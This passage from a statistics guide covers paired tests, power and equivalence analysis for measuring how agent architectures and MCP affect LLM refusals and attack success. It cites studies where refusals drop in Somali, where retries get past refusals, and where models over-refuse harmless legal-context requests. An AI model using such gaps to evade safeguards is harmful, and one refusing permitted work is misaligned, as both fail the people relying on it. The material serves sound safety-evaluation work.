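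The Bayesian intervals did well partly because the simulations drew the true accuracies from the same uniform distribution that the Bayesian method used as its prior. With mismatched priors, they generally still did at least as well as the normal-curve intervals. But the paired comparison didn't include Newcombe's or Tango's interval, so it gives no reason to avoid those.

A simple Bayesian analysis of the example uses a uniform prior over the four cells' probabilities, whereas Bowyer and colleagues use a more elaborate model of the correlation between the two outcomes. The simple analysis gives a 95% interval of roughly −26 to −1 points, close to Newcombe's. The probability that the architecture lowers refusals is 98.1%, and the remaining 1.9% is exactly half the mid-p value of 0.039. This relationship holds for any paired table under the same prior, so readers who find mid-p artificial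 can think of it as twice the Bayesian probability that the effect goes the other way.

### Two recent refusal studies

Two 2026 studies apply the exact test to paired refusals. Neither is about agent architectures, but both compare the same requests with and without a single change.

In *SomaliBench Eval*, Dahir (2026) gave four open-weight models the same 100 harmful requests in English and Somali. A judge model labeled each answer as refused, complied or unclear, except for 34 that it declined to label, which Dahir labeled instead.

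| Model | Refused, English | Refused, Somali | Discordant pairs, English only / Somali only | Exact p-value | Complied, English | Complied, Somali |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 100 | 7 | 93 / 0 | 2.0 × 10⁻²⁸ | 0 | 12 |
| Aya-23-8B | 83 | 5 | 82 / 4 | 5.8 × 10⁻²⁰ | 17 | 4 |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 96 | 25 | 73 / 2 | 1.5 × 10⁻¹⁹ | 4 | 4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 100 | 60 | 40 / 0 | 1.8 × 10⁻¹² | 0 | 10 |

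With gaps this large, every version of McNemar's test leads to the same conclusion. Dahir's reporting is a good example for smaller studies because he publishes both discordant counts, so readers who prefer mid-p can calculate it. For the two models that refused every English request, the bootstrap interval collapses to a single point, so he used Wilson intervals (96% to 100%) instead. He kept the paired bootstrap for the gaps and notes that all four intervals are above zero. But Llama and Gemma had no discordant pairs in the other direction, so no bootstrap sample could have shown a gap below zero, and the McNemar results are better evidence for those two models.

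The tiny p-values show that refusals fell, but not that the models became more harmful, since most of the Somali answers from three of the models were unclear. Compliance rose for Llama and Gemma, didn't change for Qwen and fell for Aya, even though Aya's refusals fell by 78 points. Aya's compliance fell from 17 requests to 4, which would also be significant, with an exact p-value between 0.0002 and 0.007 depending on how many requests it complied with in both languages. Dahir therefore calls the result a gap in explicit refusal. He also found that three of the models gave helpful answers to at most 2% of harmless Somali requests, so much of the gap may come from the models' poor Somali.

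*LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (Kucherenko, Brouchoud and colleagues, 2026) tested whether a model refuses more often when the user claims legal authority. It gave four small models harmless requests that resemble harmful ones, with and without an opening such as "I am a defense lawyer". It ran 1,000 requests for each combination of model, language and opening, and also tested 1,652 paragraphs from Swiss court judgments. The openings raised refusals in most comparisons. For example, claiming to work for a supreme court raised Llama's refusal rate on English requests from 7.3% to 13.2%.

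The team used a one-sided exact test, which can detect only an increase. This is legitimate if the researchers commit to the direction in advance and would treat a decrease the same way as no change. Neither condition clearly holds here. The paper calls the increase surprising and "the opposite of what one might naively expect", which suggests the researchers didn't predict it, and it doesn't mention registering the direction in advance.

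A two-sided test would double the p-value of each increase. The paper's tables mark 21 increases as significant after a correction for multiple tests, and 20 of them would still have p-values below 0.05. The exception is Qwen with the lawyer opening, whose p-value would rise from 0.045 to 0.09. The paper is already inconsistent about this result, because Qwen's increases are reported as not significant in the main text.

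The one-sided test could also have hidden a decrease. Gemma refused 0.5% of the English court paragraphs without the supreme-court opening and 0.1% with it. The one-sided p-value is 1.0, even though these percentages imply a drop from eight or nine refusals to one or two. If the paragraphs it still refused were among those it had refused before, a two-sided exact test would give a p-value between 0.008 and 0.031, before correction for multiple tests. A study of whether an architecture weakens refusals should use a two-sided test, because an architecture can also strengthen them.

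### Choosing by the number of discordant pairs

Published rules for switching between versions of the test differ. *Policies Permitting LLM Use for Polishing Peer Reviews Are Currently Not Enforceable* (2026) uses the exact test below 25 discordant pairs and the corrected chi-square from 25 up, which are the two most cautious versions. *Large-scale online semantic indexing of biomedical articles* uses mid-p below 20 and the plain chi-square above, which fits the findings of Fagerland and colleagues better. For the 9–2 split in the example, the first rule gives a p-value of 0.065 and the second gives 0.039.

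A reasonable rule for refusals is:

| Discordant pairs (b + c) | What to report |
|---|---|
| 0 to 4 | b, c and a Newcombe or Tango interval, with no claim of significance |
| 5 to 24 | The two-sided mid-p value, with the exact p-value next to it |
| 25 or more | The two-sided mid-p or chi-square value, whichever the plan names |

Every row applies only if the pairs are independent, and they aren't if many requests are variants of one another. Researchers who need a guaranteed limit on false positives should use the exact test throughout, although it needs at least six discordant pairs.

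Researchers can commit to the rule for choosing a test before they know the number of discordant pairs. Basing the choice on that total doesn't favour either direction, because you can't tell from it which arm had more refusals. Choosing after looking at the split would bias the comparison. Even with 26 discordant pairs, an 18–8 split gives a p-value of 0.050 with the chi-square version, 0.052 with mid-p and 0.076 with the exact test.

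## Sample size, and when a null result shows no effect

A high p-value can occur because two arms don't differ or because the experiment had too few pairs to detect a difference. Researchers who want to detect a difference should calculate beforehand how many pairs they need. If they want to show that something makes no practical difference, they need a different test.

### How many pairs it takes to find an effect

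Let D be the difference between a pair's two outcomes, which is 1, 0 or −1 for refusals. The estimated effect of the architecture is the average of D over N pairs, and its standard error is σ/√N, where σ² is the variance of D. The estimate is significant at the usual 5% threshold if it is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

Power is the probability of a significant result when there is a real effect of a given size, δ. If δ is exactly 1.96 standard errors, about half of all experiments will get an estimate below the threshold, so power is only 50%. For 80% power, δ has to be another 0.84 standard errors larger:

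δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × σ/√N

Solving for N gives the required number of pairs:

N = (z₁₋α/₂ + z₁₋β)² σ² / δ²

Here z₁₋α/₂ is 1.96, set by the significance threshold, and z₁₋β is 0.84, set by the power. The square of their sum is about 7.85.

For refusals, D² is 1 for a discordant pair and 0 for any other. Its average is therefore the share of discordant pairs, p_d, and the variance is σ² = p_d − δ², which is close to p_d when δ is small. With 10% discordant pairs and a true effect of 5 percentage points, σ² is 0.0975 and the experiment needs about 310 pairs.

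Two comparisons with the same number of pairs can therefore detect effects of different sizes. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026), which tests ways of helping models answer questions about videos, found discordant shares of only 2.5% to 7.5% for one technique. A gain of 3.0 points from that technique was stronger evidence than a gain of 3.5 points from another technique that changed more answers. The paper also points out that an experiment can still detect effects below the 80% power level, but it misses them more often.

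### A shortcut that gives half the number

Researchers who know the two rates and their correlation, but not the discordant share, can calculate σ² from those instead. Kotawala works through an example with rates of 65% and 60% and a correlation of 0.30:

σ² = 0.65 × 0.35 + 0.60 × 0.40 − 2 × 0.30 × √(0.65 × 0.35 × 0.60 × 0.40) = 0.327

Dividing 7.85 × 0.327 by 0.05² gives 1,028 pairs. A common shortcut gives only 515, which would leave the experiment with about 51% power instead of 80%. The shortcut divides 7.85 by h², where h is Cohen's h, a measure of the distance between two rates. It then multiplies the result, 736, by 1 − 0.30 to allow for the pairing. The final number is too small because 7.85/h² includes the random variation of only one arm, while a difference between two arms contains the variation of both.

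Kotawala reports that three of five tools (Cohen's 1988 textbook formula, the program G*Power and the R package pwr) lead to this error if the user adjusts their output. A fourth, the Python library statsmodels, returns 1,471, which leads to roughly the right answer (1,030). The fifth, Kotawala's own package, calculates the paired number directly. The usual formula for two independent groups is 2 × 7.85/h², or 1,471 per group, so it's worth checking what your version of a tool returns before adjusting the result.

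Kotawala doesn't claim that published studies make this mistake, but one planned study comes close. *Risk Governance for Generative AI Mental Health Support* (2026) compares a model with and without a safety layer. Without pilot data, it set h at 0.20 and calculated 197 conversations per model, which is 7.85/0.04 rounded up. For small effects, the correct number of pairs is about 2(1 − ρ) × 7.85/h², where ρ is the correlation between the arms. So 197 is enough only if ρ is at least 0.5, although the paper describes it as an upper bound. If ρ were 0.2, the study would need about 314 pairs.

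### Guessing the discordant share

The discordant share is usually the hardest number to guess in advance. It was between 5% and 20% in *Biases in the Blind Spot* (2026), which compares models' decisions on paired inputs. *Safety Under Scaffolding* reports 14.8% across 46,354 comparisons of a scaffold with a direct call. Assuming 10% is therefore reasonable for a small change to a system, but a change that strongly affects refusals will produce a larger share.

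A small pilot gives only a rough estimate of how many pairs an experiment needs. If 5 of 50 pilot pairs are discordant, the 95% Wilson interval for the true share of discordant pairs runs from 4% to 21%, and the required number of pairs varies by the same factor of five. It is safer to plan for a share near the top of the range. Researchers can also count the discordant pairs partway through, without looking at which way they split, and extend the experiment if there are more than they planned for.

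Like the paired t-test, the formula becomes unreliable when there are few discordant pairs. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) calculates power for an exact test on 60 tasks, assuming that every change goes in the same direction. The result is significant only if at least six tasks (10%) change. A true effect of 5 percentage points would produce that many changes only 7.9% of the time, and detecting it with 80% power would take 157 tasks.

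With 60 tasks, 10 points is the smallest *observed* difference that can be significant. The paper calls this the minimum detectable effect, which is a little misleading. Under its assumptions, a true effect of 10 points would produce the six or more changes needed for significance in only about 56% of experiments, so reliable detection requires a larger true effect.

An effect is harder to detect when some pairs change in one direction and others in the opposite direction. *Qistas* (2026), a protocol for testing models' fairness, raised its set of refusal tests from 30 pairs to 50 because 30 could reveal only flagrant differences, but 50 is still few. If 30% of the pairs are discordant, there are 15 discordant pairs, and an exact test has 80% power only if they favor one direction about 84% of the time, a gap of about 20 percentage points. A 3-to-1 split needs about 30 discordant pairs for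 the same power, which would be 60% of the set.

### What the latency check can rule out

Maloyan and Namiot simulated MCP's delay in the direct-call arm and also tested whether latency affects refusals. They report only that a paired t-test gave "p > 0.3, n = 200". They give no refusal rates, discordant pairs or confidence interval, so estimating the size of effect the test could have detected requires an assumption.

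Suppose n refers to 200 pairs and 10% of them were discordant. The standard error is then √(0.10/200), or 2.2 percentage points. The table shows the results for this discordant share and two others.

| Assumed discordant share | Standard error | Smallest effect found with 80% power | 95% interval around the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 1.6 pp | 4.4 pp | ±3.1 pp |
| 10% | 2.2 pp | 6.3 pp | ±4.4 pp |
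| 20% | 3.2 pp | 8.9 pp | ±6.2 pp |

If n means 200 runs, which make only 100 pairs, the numbers for a 10% share are the same as those in the last row.

If 10% of the pairs are discordant, there are 20 discordant pairs, and a p-value above 0.3 means that they split no more unevenly than 12–8. A 12–8 split is a difference of 2 points, with a 95% interval from about −2.4 to +6.4 points. That result would be consistent with no effect, but also with a latency effect of 5 or 6 points. A true effect of 3 points would have given a significant result only about 27% of the time.

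The check still helps in judging whether latency caused the main results. The gaps in attack success between MCP and direct calls were at least 16.6 points, and if latency changed refusals by nearly that much, 200 pairs would almost certainly have shown it. So latency is unlikely to explain all of any of those gaps, assuming that delay affects refusals and attack success by similar amounts. The check doesn't show that latency has no effect on refusals. It would be weak support for a study with a smaller gap, such as the 9.3 points that Gasmi and colleagues found for attacks on the model, because a latency effect of 5 points could account for about half of that gap.

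These calculations use the sample size and an assumed discordant share. They don't use the observed difference, because power calculated from it follows directly from the p-value and so adds no information.

### Testing for equivalence

To show that latency makes no practical difference, researchers need an equivalence test. In an ordinary test, they assume there is no effect and look for evidence against that assumption. In an equivalence test, they assume the effect is at least as large as some margin, m, and look for evidence that it is smaller. As *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* (2026) puts it, this "shifts the burden of proof". Singh (2026), in *Certifying Compressed Language Models*, makes the same point about claims that a compressed model is as good as the original, since a small enough test cannot detect any difference between them.

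The standard method is TOST, short for two one-sided tests. Let d be the observed difference and SE its standard error.

1. Choose the equivalence margin, m, before seeing any results.
2. Test whether the true difference is above −m. This test succeeds at the 5% level if (d + m)/SE is more than 1.645.
3. Test whether the true difference is below +m. This test succeeds if (m − d)/SE is more than 1.645.
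4. Claim equivalence only if both tests succeed. The larger of the two p-values is the p-value for equivalence.

Suppose an experiment has 400 pairs, of which 40 are discordant. The model refuses only in the direct-call arm in 22 of them and only in the architecture arm in 18. The refusal rate is therefore 1 point lower in the architecture arm, with a standard error of 1.58 points. With a margin of ±5 points, the two test statistics are 4/1.58 = 2.5 and 6/1.58 = 3.8, so both tests succeed and the p-value is 0.006. With a margin of ±2 points, the first statistic is 1/1.58 = 0.63, and the p-value is 0.26. The data therefore show equivalence within 5 points but not within 2. An ordinary test for a difference gives p = 0.53, which doesn't show whether the arms are equivalent within either margin.

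Both tests succeed exactly when the interval d ± 1.645 × SE lies between −m and +m, so it is enough to check the interval. This is a 90% confidence interval, because it leaves out 5% at each end. In the example, it runs from −3.6 to +1.6 points. The risk of wrongly claiming equivalence is still at most 5%, because the true difference can't be beyond both margins at once.

The latency check might pass such a test, depending on how the discordant pairs split. With 20 discordant pairs out of 200, the 90% interval is the observed difference plus or minus 3.7 percentage points. A 10–10 or 11–9 split would establish equivalence within ±5 points, but a 12–8 split would not, because its interval reaches 5.7. No split would establish equivalence within ±2 points.

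Like the bootstrap interval, this interval shrinks to zero width when there are no discordant pairs, so it appears to show equivalence within any margin. With 50 pairs and no disagreements, Tango's 90% interval is still ±5.1 points, slightly too wide to show equivalence within ±5. Showing equivalence within ±2 would require 133 pairs with no disagreements.

### How many pairs equivalence takes

If the true difference is zero, the estimate can stray too far in either direction. For 80% power, the chance of failing on each side has to be about 10%, which corresponds to a z-value of 1.28 instead of 0.84:

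N = (1.645 + 1.28)² × p_d / m²

With 10% discordant pairs, this gives about 2,140 pairs for a margin of ±2 points and 340 for ±5. The table compares these sample sizes with those needed to detect a difference, all at 80% power.

| Discordant share | Detect a 5 pp effect | Show equivalence within ±5 pp | Detect a 2 pp effect | Show equivalence within ±2 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 150 | 170 | 970 | 1,070 |
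| 10% | 310 | 340 | 1,950 | 2,140 |
| 20% | 620 | 690 | 3,920 | 4,280 |

Halving the margin quadruples the number of pairs needed. A true difference smaller than the margin raises the number further, because the interval is then centered closer to one edge of the margin. If the true difference is 1 point, showing equivalence within ±2 points takes about 6,180 pairs at 10% discordance, almost three times as many as with no difference.

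Singh publishes tables of this kind for compressed models but uses 0.84 where the formula above has 1.28. For 10% discordance and ±2 points, the result is 1,546 pairs, which give about 60% power when the true difference is zero, not the stated 80%. In Singh's main example, two compressed versions of one model disagree on 17.66% of 1,000 maths problems, although their accuracies are only 0.58 points apart. That test was much too small to show equivalence within ±2 points, which would take 2,730 problems by Singh's calculation and about 3,780 to actually reach 80% power.

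Two systems with equivalent rates can still behave differently on individual cases. Singh compared 1,707 sets of results from compressed and original models and found 145 with identical accuracy. In 128 of those, the two models got different questions right. A study that claims equivalence should therefore report both b and c, the two counts of cases on which the systems disagree, just as a study that uses McNemar's test should.

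All these numbers assume independent pairs, and related test cases raise them.

### Choosing the margin

Any difference will pass an equivalence test if the margin is wide enough, so a claim of equivalence is credible only if the margin is justified. Researchers often give no justification. Singh audited 16 published claims that compressed models match their originals, and none had stated a numerical margin in advance.

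One way to justify an equivalence margin is to compare it with the effect being studied. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) tested whether eight high-scoring models were equivalent. It set the margin at 5 points because the gap between these models and the next group was 30 to 48 points, and it also reported results for margins of 3 and 7. A margin can also be based on measurement error. *The Blindness of Document-Level Translation Evaluation* used 3 points on a 100-point quality scale, partly because human raters typically disagree by more than that.

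For a latency check, the margin can be set relative to the architecture effect that latency might explain. A margin of one-tenth of Maloyan and Namiot's smallest gap, 16.6 points, is about 1.7 points and requires about 3,100 pairs at 10% discordance. One-tenth of the 9.3-point gap that Gasmi and colleagues found would require about 9,900. But one-tenth is only a convention, and it matters more whether the main conclusion would survive a latency effect as large as the margin. If latency explained 5 points of the 16.6-point gap, 11.6 would remain, so a margin of ±5 points, with 340 pairs, could be defensible. The same margin would be too wide for the 9.3-point gap.

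The margin also has to be smaller than any effect that would matter. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) tested for equivalence within 5 points, but 5 points was also its threshold for an effect of interest, a problem the paper acknowledges. The test used three average scores per condition. The researchers had results for 5,000 individual problems but hadn't linked them across conditions, so they couldn't run a paired test.

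Passing a margin chosen after the results are known is much weaker evidence, since it's easy to pick one that the data will satisfy. *PRISM* (2026), a study of tool-calling models, added a margin of ±7 points at a reviewer's suggestion after the main results were known, and all five comparisons passed. The paper rightly calls the analysis exploratory and says nobody had established 7 points as negligible.

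Researchers who have no good reason for a particular margin can report the narrowest one their data support, as *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) does. This margin is the distance from zero to the farther end of the 90% interval, or |d| + 1.645 × SE. In the example with 400 pairs, it is 3.6 points. Readers can compare it with whatever difference matters to them. For the latency check, the margin would be between 3.7 and 5.7 points under the 10% assumption, which is a more useful result than "p > 0.3".

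### Significant and equivalent at the same time

A statistically significant difference can still be too small to matter. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, safe outputs fell by 0.8 points under the ReAct scaffold, a significant drop (p = 0.017 after Holm's correction for testing several scaffolds). The 90% interval for the change, −1.19 to −0.30 points, is within Gringras's preregistered margin of ±2 points, so the result also passes the equivalence test. The study had about 15,000 outputs in each arm, enough to distinguish a difference of less than one point from zero.

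Gringras's results include all four combinations of the two tests:

| | Equivalent within ±2 pp | Equivalence not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Significant difference | ReAct, all benchmarks: −0.8 pp (−1.19 to −0.30) | Map-reduce, all benchmarks: −7.3 pp |
| No significant difference | ReAct, social bias: −0.21 pp (−0.72 to +0.31) | Map-reduce, sycophancy: +0.24 pp (−1.54 to +2.07) |

Only the first of the two results in the bottom row supports the conclusion that the scaffold makes no practical difference on that benchmark. The second is narrowly inconclusive, even though the two results are almost the same size and an ordinary test would lead to the same conclusion for both.

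Gringras chose a margin of 2 points because he thought it was the smallest difference that could plausibly affect a decision to deploy a model. This margin is also smaller than the spread between models on any of his benchmarks. The choice is reasonable but partly a judgement, and the ReAct result would not pass with a margin of ±1 point. *NOLLI* (2026), which compares models on English and Korean puzzles, depends more heavily on its margin. It found significant differences of up to 4.8 points for four models but called the results practically equivalent because its margin was ±10. With a margin of ±5, at least the largest difference would almost certainly have failed.

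The ReAct effect stays small in every analysis, but its significance depends on which models are included and whether the analysis uses the pairing. The effect is no longer significant without Claude Opus 4.6 (−0.5 points, p = 0.159) or without Gemini (−0.4 points, p = 0.109). It also loses significance when the pairing is ignored, because the 95% interval widens to between −1.7 and +0.2 points. The 90% interval, from −1.6 to +0.1, still fits inside the margin.

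The equivalence holds for the average over four benchmarks, but not for every benchmark. On three of them, the ReAct scaffold is equivalent to a direct call within ±2 points. On the refusal benchmark, which is the closest of the four to a security test, it scores 5.24 points lower, with a 90% interval from −6.39 to −4.13. The overall result is therefore not evidence that ReAct has no effect on refusals.

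## Repeated runs, several models and several attack types

A model can refuse a request and then comply with the same request a minute later. Researchers therefore often run each case several times, and many also test several models and types of attack. The extra runs help, but a statistical test that assumes independent pairs will overstate how much evidence they add. A single average can also hide differences in the effect between models.

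### Why answers change between runs

At each step, a model gives every possible next token a probability. With a temperature above zero, the software draws the next token at random, so the answers vary. Even at temperature 0, where it always takes the most probable token, the same input often gives different outputs because the probabilities change slightly from run to run.

The cause is the same rounding that lets batch size affect a model's output. Computers round after each step of a calculation, so the order of the steps can affect the result. In double-precision arithmetic, (0.1 + 0.2) + 0.3 gives 0.6000000000000001, while 0.1 + (0.2 + 0.3) gives 0.6. A graphics processor adds thousands of numbers, and the order in which it adds them can depend on the other requests in the batch.

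Fu, Martínez and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Reproducibility*, ran each setting 50 times on four open-weight models and four types of processor. Probabilities near 0 or 1 barely changed between runs, but those between 0.1 and 0.9 changed noticeably. The models' raw scores varied by similar amounts whatever the probability, but converting scores to probabilities shrinks this variation near 0 and 1. With two candidate tokens, for example, increasing the gap between their scores by 0.1 raises a probability of 0.5 to 0.525, but raises 0.99 only to 0.991.

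At temperature 0, a tiny rounding difference changes the output only if the two most probable tokens are almost tied. If one of them begins a refusal ("I can't") and the other an answer ("Here is"), that difference can determine whether the model refuses or answers.

Longer outputs have more places where a near-tie between candidate tokens can occur. In *Non-Determinism of "Deterministic" LLM Settings*, Atil, Aykent and colleagues (2024) ran eight multiple-choice tasks ten times each at temperature 0 and found that a model's accuracy on one task could vary by up to 15% between runs. Models that wrote longer answers were less consistent. An architecture arm usually produces more text than a direct call, so its results may vary more. Llama-3-8B gave the same results on every run when they ran it on their own hardware without the usual speed optimisations, so part of the variation probably comes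 from how providers serve the models.

### How often refusals change

In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2026) gave 876 harmful prompts to four small open-weight models. Each model answered every prompt 20 times, five times at each of four temperatures. A judge model labelled each answer as a refusal, partial compliance or full compliance. The table shows the share of prompts whose label changed at least once.

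| Model | Five runs at temperature 0 | Five runs at temperature 1 | All 20 runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 4.9% | 12.6% | 18.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 5.1% | 23.6% | 27.3% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 9.2% | 22.8% | 26.3% |
| Qwen 3 8B | 12.0% | 18.4% | 27.7% |

Some of these changes are between refusal and partial compliance. With only two labels, the average over all 20 runs falls from 24.9% to 17.8% if partial compliance counts as compliance, and to 11.4% if it counts as refusal.

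The judge also caused some of the changes. At temperature 0, Qwen 2.5 gave five identical answers to each of 154 prompts, but for nine of those prompts the judge did not give all five answers the same label. So at least nine of that model's 81 label changes at temperature 0 came from the judge. For Llama, the judge labelled identical answers differently for only one of 643 prompts.

Labels varied more for some kinds of request than for others. For 89% of the 112 prompts about copyrighted material, fewer than 16 of 20 runs received the same label, while this happened for none of the 15 prompts about self-harm. A test set with many borderline requests will therefore produce more variation than one with blatant requests. Larsen tested no model larger than 12 billion parameters, so the rates may not apply to current commercial models.

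### Comparing an arm with itself

Suppose a model refuses a prompt with probability p each time. If researchers run the prompt twice in the same arm, the two outcomes differ with probability

p(1 − p) + (1 − p)p = 2p(1 − p)

At p = 0.9, 18% of pairs would be discordant even if the architecture had no effect. In an experiment with 100 such prompts, that is about 18 pairs.

| Chance of refusal in each run | Two runs differ | At least one of five runs differs |
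|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 94% |
| 70% | 42% | 83% |
| 90% | 18% | 41% |
| 99% | 2% | 5% |

The last column shows that Larsen's percentages aren't directly comparable with the discordant share in a paired experiment, because more runs give a label more chances to change. Larsen's figures for average agreement imply that any two runs would differ on roughly 2% to 6% of prompts at temperature 0, and on 6% to 12% at temperature 1. A comparison of two architectures at temperature 1 could therefore have 10% discordant pairs from run-to-run variation alone.

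The average refusal rate isn't enough to calculate how much results vary between runs. A model that always refuses the same 90 of 100 prompts and never refuses the rest has a refusal rate of 90% and no variation. At that average, the expected share of prompts whose outcome differs between two runs is at most 18%. To measure the actual share, researchers have to run the direct-call arm twice, interleave both runs with the architecture arm, and score them all with the same judge.

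Comparing two runs of the same arm can also reveal faults. Random changes should go in both directions about equally often, so 20 changes in one direction and 3 in the other suggest that the service, the tools' data or the judge changed.

McNemar's test already allows for random changes, but they add noise that makes a real effect harder to detect. They can also mislead anyone who interprets the discordant pairs directly. Reporting that an architecture "changed the model's decision on 18% of requests" would be wrong if two direct calls differ just as often.

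If researchers run both arms twice, they can separate the two sources of change. Let p_D and p_A be a prompt's refusal probabilities in the direct-call and architecture arms. The chance that one run from each arm will differ, minus the average chance that two runs from the same arm will differ, is

[p_D(1 − p_A) + p_A(1 − p_D)] − [p_D(1 − p_D) + p_A(1 − p_A)] = (p_A − p_D)²

Suppose an architecture lowers the refusal probability from 90% to 50% for half the prompts and raises it from 50% to 90% for the other half. The average effect is zero, and McNemar's test will usually find no significant difference. But two runs of the same prompt have different outcomes 50% of the time when they come from different arms, and only 34% of the time when they come from the same arm. The difference, 0.16, is the mean squared change in refusal probability, so a typical prompt's refusal probability changed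 by √0.16, or 40 points.

### Mean, majority or every run

Halloran (2025), in *MCP Safety Training*, tested models on harmful requests that target an MCP server's file tools in friendly wording, such as a casual request to look for passwords in a log file. Halloran ran each request ten times and calculated three refusal rates. The mean rate is the share of all runs that end in a refusal, the majority rate is the share of requests refused in more than half their runs, and the strict rate is the share of requests refused in every run.

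| Model and added protection | Mean | Majority | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, with refusal training and example requests in the prompt | 97% | 99.1% | 79.8% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B, with example requests in the prompt | 64.3% | 66.1% | 19.3% |

The second row also shows that the requests differ greatly in difficulty. If every request had the same 64.3% chance of being refused, the model would have refused only about 1% of them ten times in a row.

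Halloran recommends the strict rate because one successful attack can give an attacker control of a computer, which is a good reason to use it when the attacker can try again. Larsen's results also show that repetition can work, although the model complied at least once in 20 runs for only 454 of the 3,504 combinations of model and prompt (13%). For those combinations, an attacker would typically need about two attempts.

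The strict rate depends heavily on the number of runs. A model that refuses a request 90% of the time has a 59% chance of refusing it in all of five runs, and a 35% chance of refusing it in all of ten. Both arms therefore need the same number of runs, and strict rates from studies with different numbers of runs can't be compared.

The choice of measure can also make the same effect look large or negligible. Suppose an architecture lowers the probability of refusal from 99% to 95% for every request, and each request has five runs in each arm:

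| Measure | Direct-call arm | Architecture arm | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 99.0% | 95.0% | −4.0 pp |
| Majority | 100.0% | 99.9% | −0.1 pp |
| Strict | 95.1% | 77.4% | −17.7 pp |

The mean is the best main measure for comparing architectures, because it estimates the average effect on a single attempt and doesn't depend on the number of runs. The strict rate is a useful second measure, because it reflects the risk from repeated attempts. The majority rate is the least informative for security, since it counts a request as safe even if the model answers it in four runs out of ten. It also needs a rule for ties. Halloran counts a 5–5 split as not refused.

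### Why repeats are not new pairs

An experiment that runs 20 prompts ten times in each arm has 200 pairs of outcomes, but only 20 prompts. If an architecture strongly affects the outcomes on one prompt, all ten of that prompt's pairs will tend to show the effect. Ten pairs from different prompts would give more information about how the architecture affects outcomes across prompts in general.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures how similar the results for one prompt are. Here it applies to the differences between the arms. It is 0 if two differences from the same prompt are no more alike than two from different prompts, and 1 if all the differences for a prompt are the same. With m pairs per prompt, the variance of the estimated effect is larger than it would be with independent pairs by a factor called the design effect:

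design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ICC

With ten pairs per prompt and an ICC of 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 9 × 0.5 = 5.5. The 200 pairs therefore carry as much information as about 36 independent pairs (200 / 5.5).

| Pairs per prompt | Total pairs from 20 prompts | Equivalent independent pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 | 20 |
| 2 | 40 | 27 |
| 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 10 | 200 | 36 |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | 40 |

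Ignoring the repeats can make weak evidence look like a clear result. Suppose 44 of the 200 pairs are discordant and split 30–14. The chi-square version of McNemar's test gives z = 2.41 and p = 0.016. Dividing z by the square root of the design effect reduces it to 1.03 and raises p to 0.30.

Repeats add more information when the architecture affects all prompts similarly and most of the variation is random. With an ICC of 0.05, the same 200 pairs would be equivalent to about 138 independent pairs. The ICC is hard to guess in advance, so if new prompts are easy to write, running 200 prompts once is usually better than running 20 prompts ten times. Two runs per arm are a good compromise because they also provide the same-arm comparison. More repeats make sense when each attack takes days to build.

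### Analysing repeated runs

The simplest solution is to reduce each prompt to one number. If the model refuses a prompt in nine of ten direct calls and six of ten runs with the architecture, the difference in refusal rate for that prompt is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3. Twenty prompts give 20 differences, and a paired t-test on them uses the correct sample size of 20.

A sign-flip test also works on these 20 numbers, but it has to reverse the sign of each prompt's difference as a whole, because reversing each run separately would again treat the repeats as independent. The test needs at least six differences to reach a two-sided p-value below 0.05, so researchers need at least six prompts, however many times they run each one.

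Researchers can compute a confidence interval with a cluster bootstrap, which resamples whole prompts and keeps each prompt's runs together. *Safety Under Scaffolding* uses this method with 2,000 resamples. Whenever a resample includes a test item, it includes its answers from every model under every condition.

Regression is more convenient when an experiment has several models, architectures and benchmarks. Gringras's main analysis is a logistic regression:

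log[P(safe) / P(unsafe)] = baseline + scaffold effect + model effect + benchmark effect

Ordinary logistic regression would treat all 60,112 outputs as independent. Gringras used cluster-robust standard errors instead, which allow outputs for the same item to be correlated. A mixed logistic regression gives each prompt its own random baseline, which accounts for some prompts being easier to refuse than others. If the architecture's effect also varies between prompts, the model needs a random effect for that too.

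Cluster-robust standard errors are often too small when there are few clusters. With only 20 prompts, the sign-flip test is safer.

### Related prompts and different models

Results from different prompts can be correlated. Fifty attacks made from one template may all succeed or fail for the same reason, so the template may be a better unit of analysis than the prompt.

Kotawala shows how much this can matter on MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. He compared adjacent models in the top ten and calculated whether the benchmark was large enough to detect each of the nine observed gaps with 80% power. It was too small for four of the gaps when he treated all questions as independent, and for six when he clustered them by subject.

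One of the two extra cases is the 6.6-point gap between the fourth and fifth models. If the questions had been independent, 432 would have been enough to detect it. The ICC within subjects was only 0.036, but because each subject had about 859 questions, even this small correlation produced a design effect of 31.5 and raised the requirement to 13,621 questions.

The number of unresolved gaps depends on how Kotawala defines the clusters. Random groups again gave four, as expected, while groups based on difficulty gave nine. Clustering by subject makes sense if the 14 subjects stand for a wider range of possible subjects, but it isn't needed for a claim about performance on only these 14, in these proportions.

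In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) sent 141 prompts about protein design to 19 models, five times each. The odds of refusal were 21 times higher for Anthropic's models than for the others. Clustering the results by prompt gave a 95% interval of 14.6 to 30.3, while clustering them by model gave 5.7 to 77.6. The wider interval is better for a claim about providers, because the comparison includes only four Anthropic models, no matter how many prompts each one received.

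Likewise, Gringras's intervals show how much the average effect on his six models could change with new test items, but not how much it could change with six new models.

### Three or more arms

An experiment with a direct call, a function-calling loop and MCP has three arms, and McNemar's test compares only two. Cochran's Q extends it to any number of arms that run the same cases. Let k be the number of arms, G_j the number of refusals in arm j, and L_i the number of arms in which the model refuses case i. Then

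Q = (k − 1) × [k ΣG_j² − (ΣG_j)²] / (k ΣL_i − ΣL_i²)

If the arms have the same refusal rate, Q approximately follows a chi-square distribution with k − 1 degrees of freedom. With two arms, Q equals McNemar's chi-square statistic. Cases with the same outcome in every arm do not affect Q.

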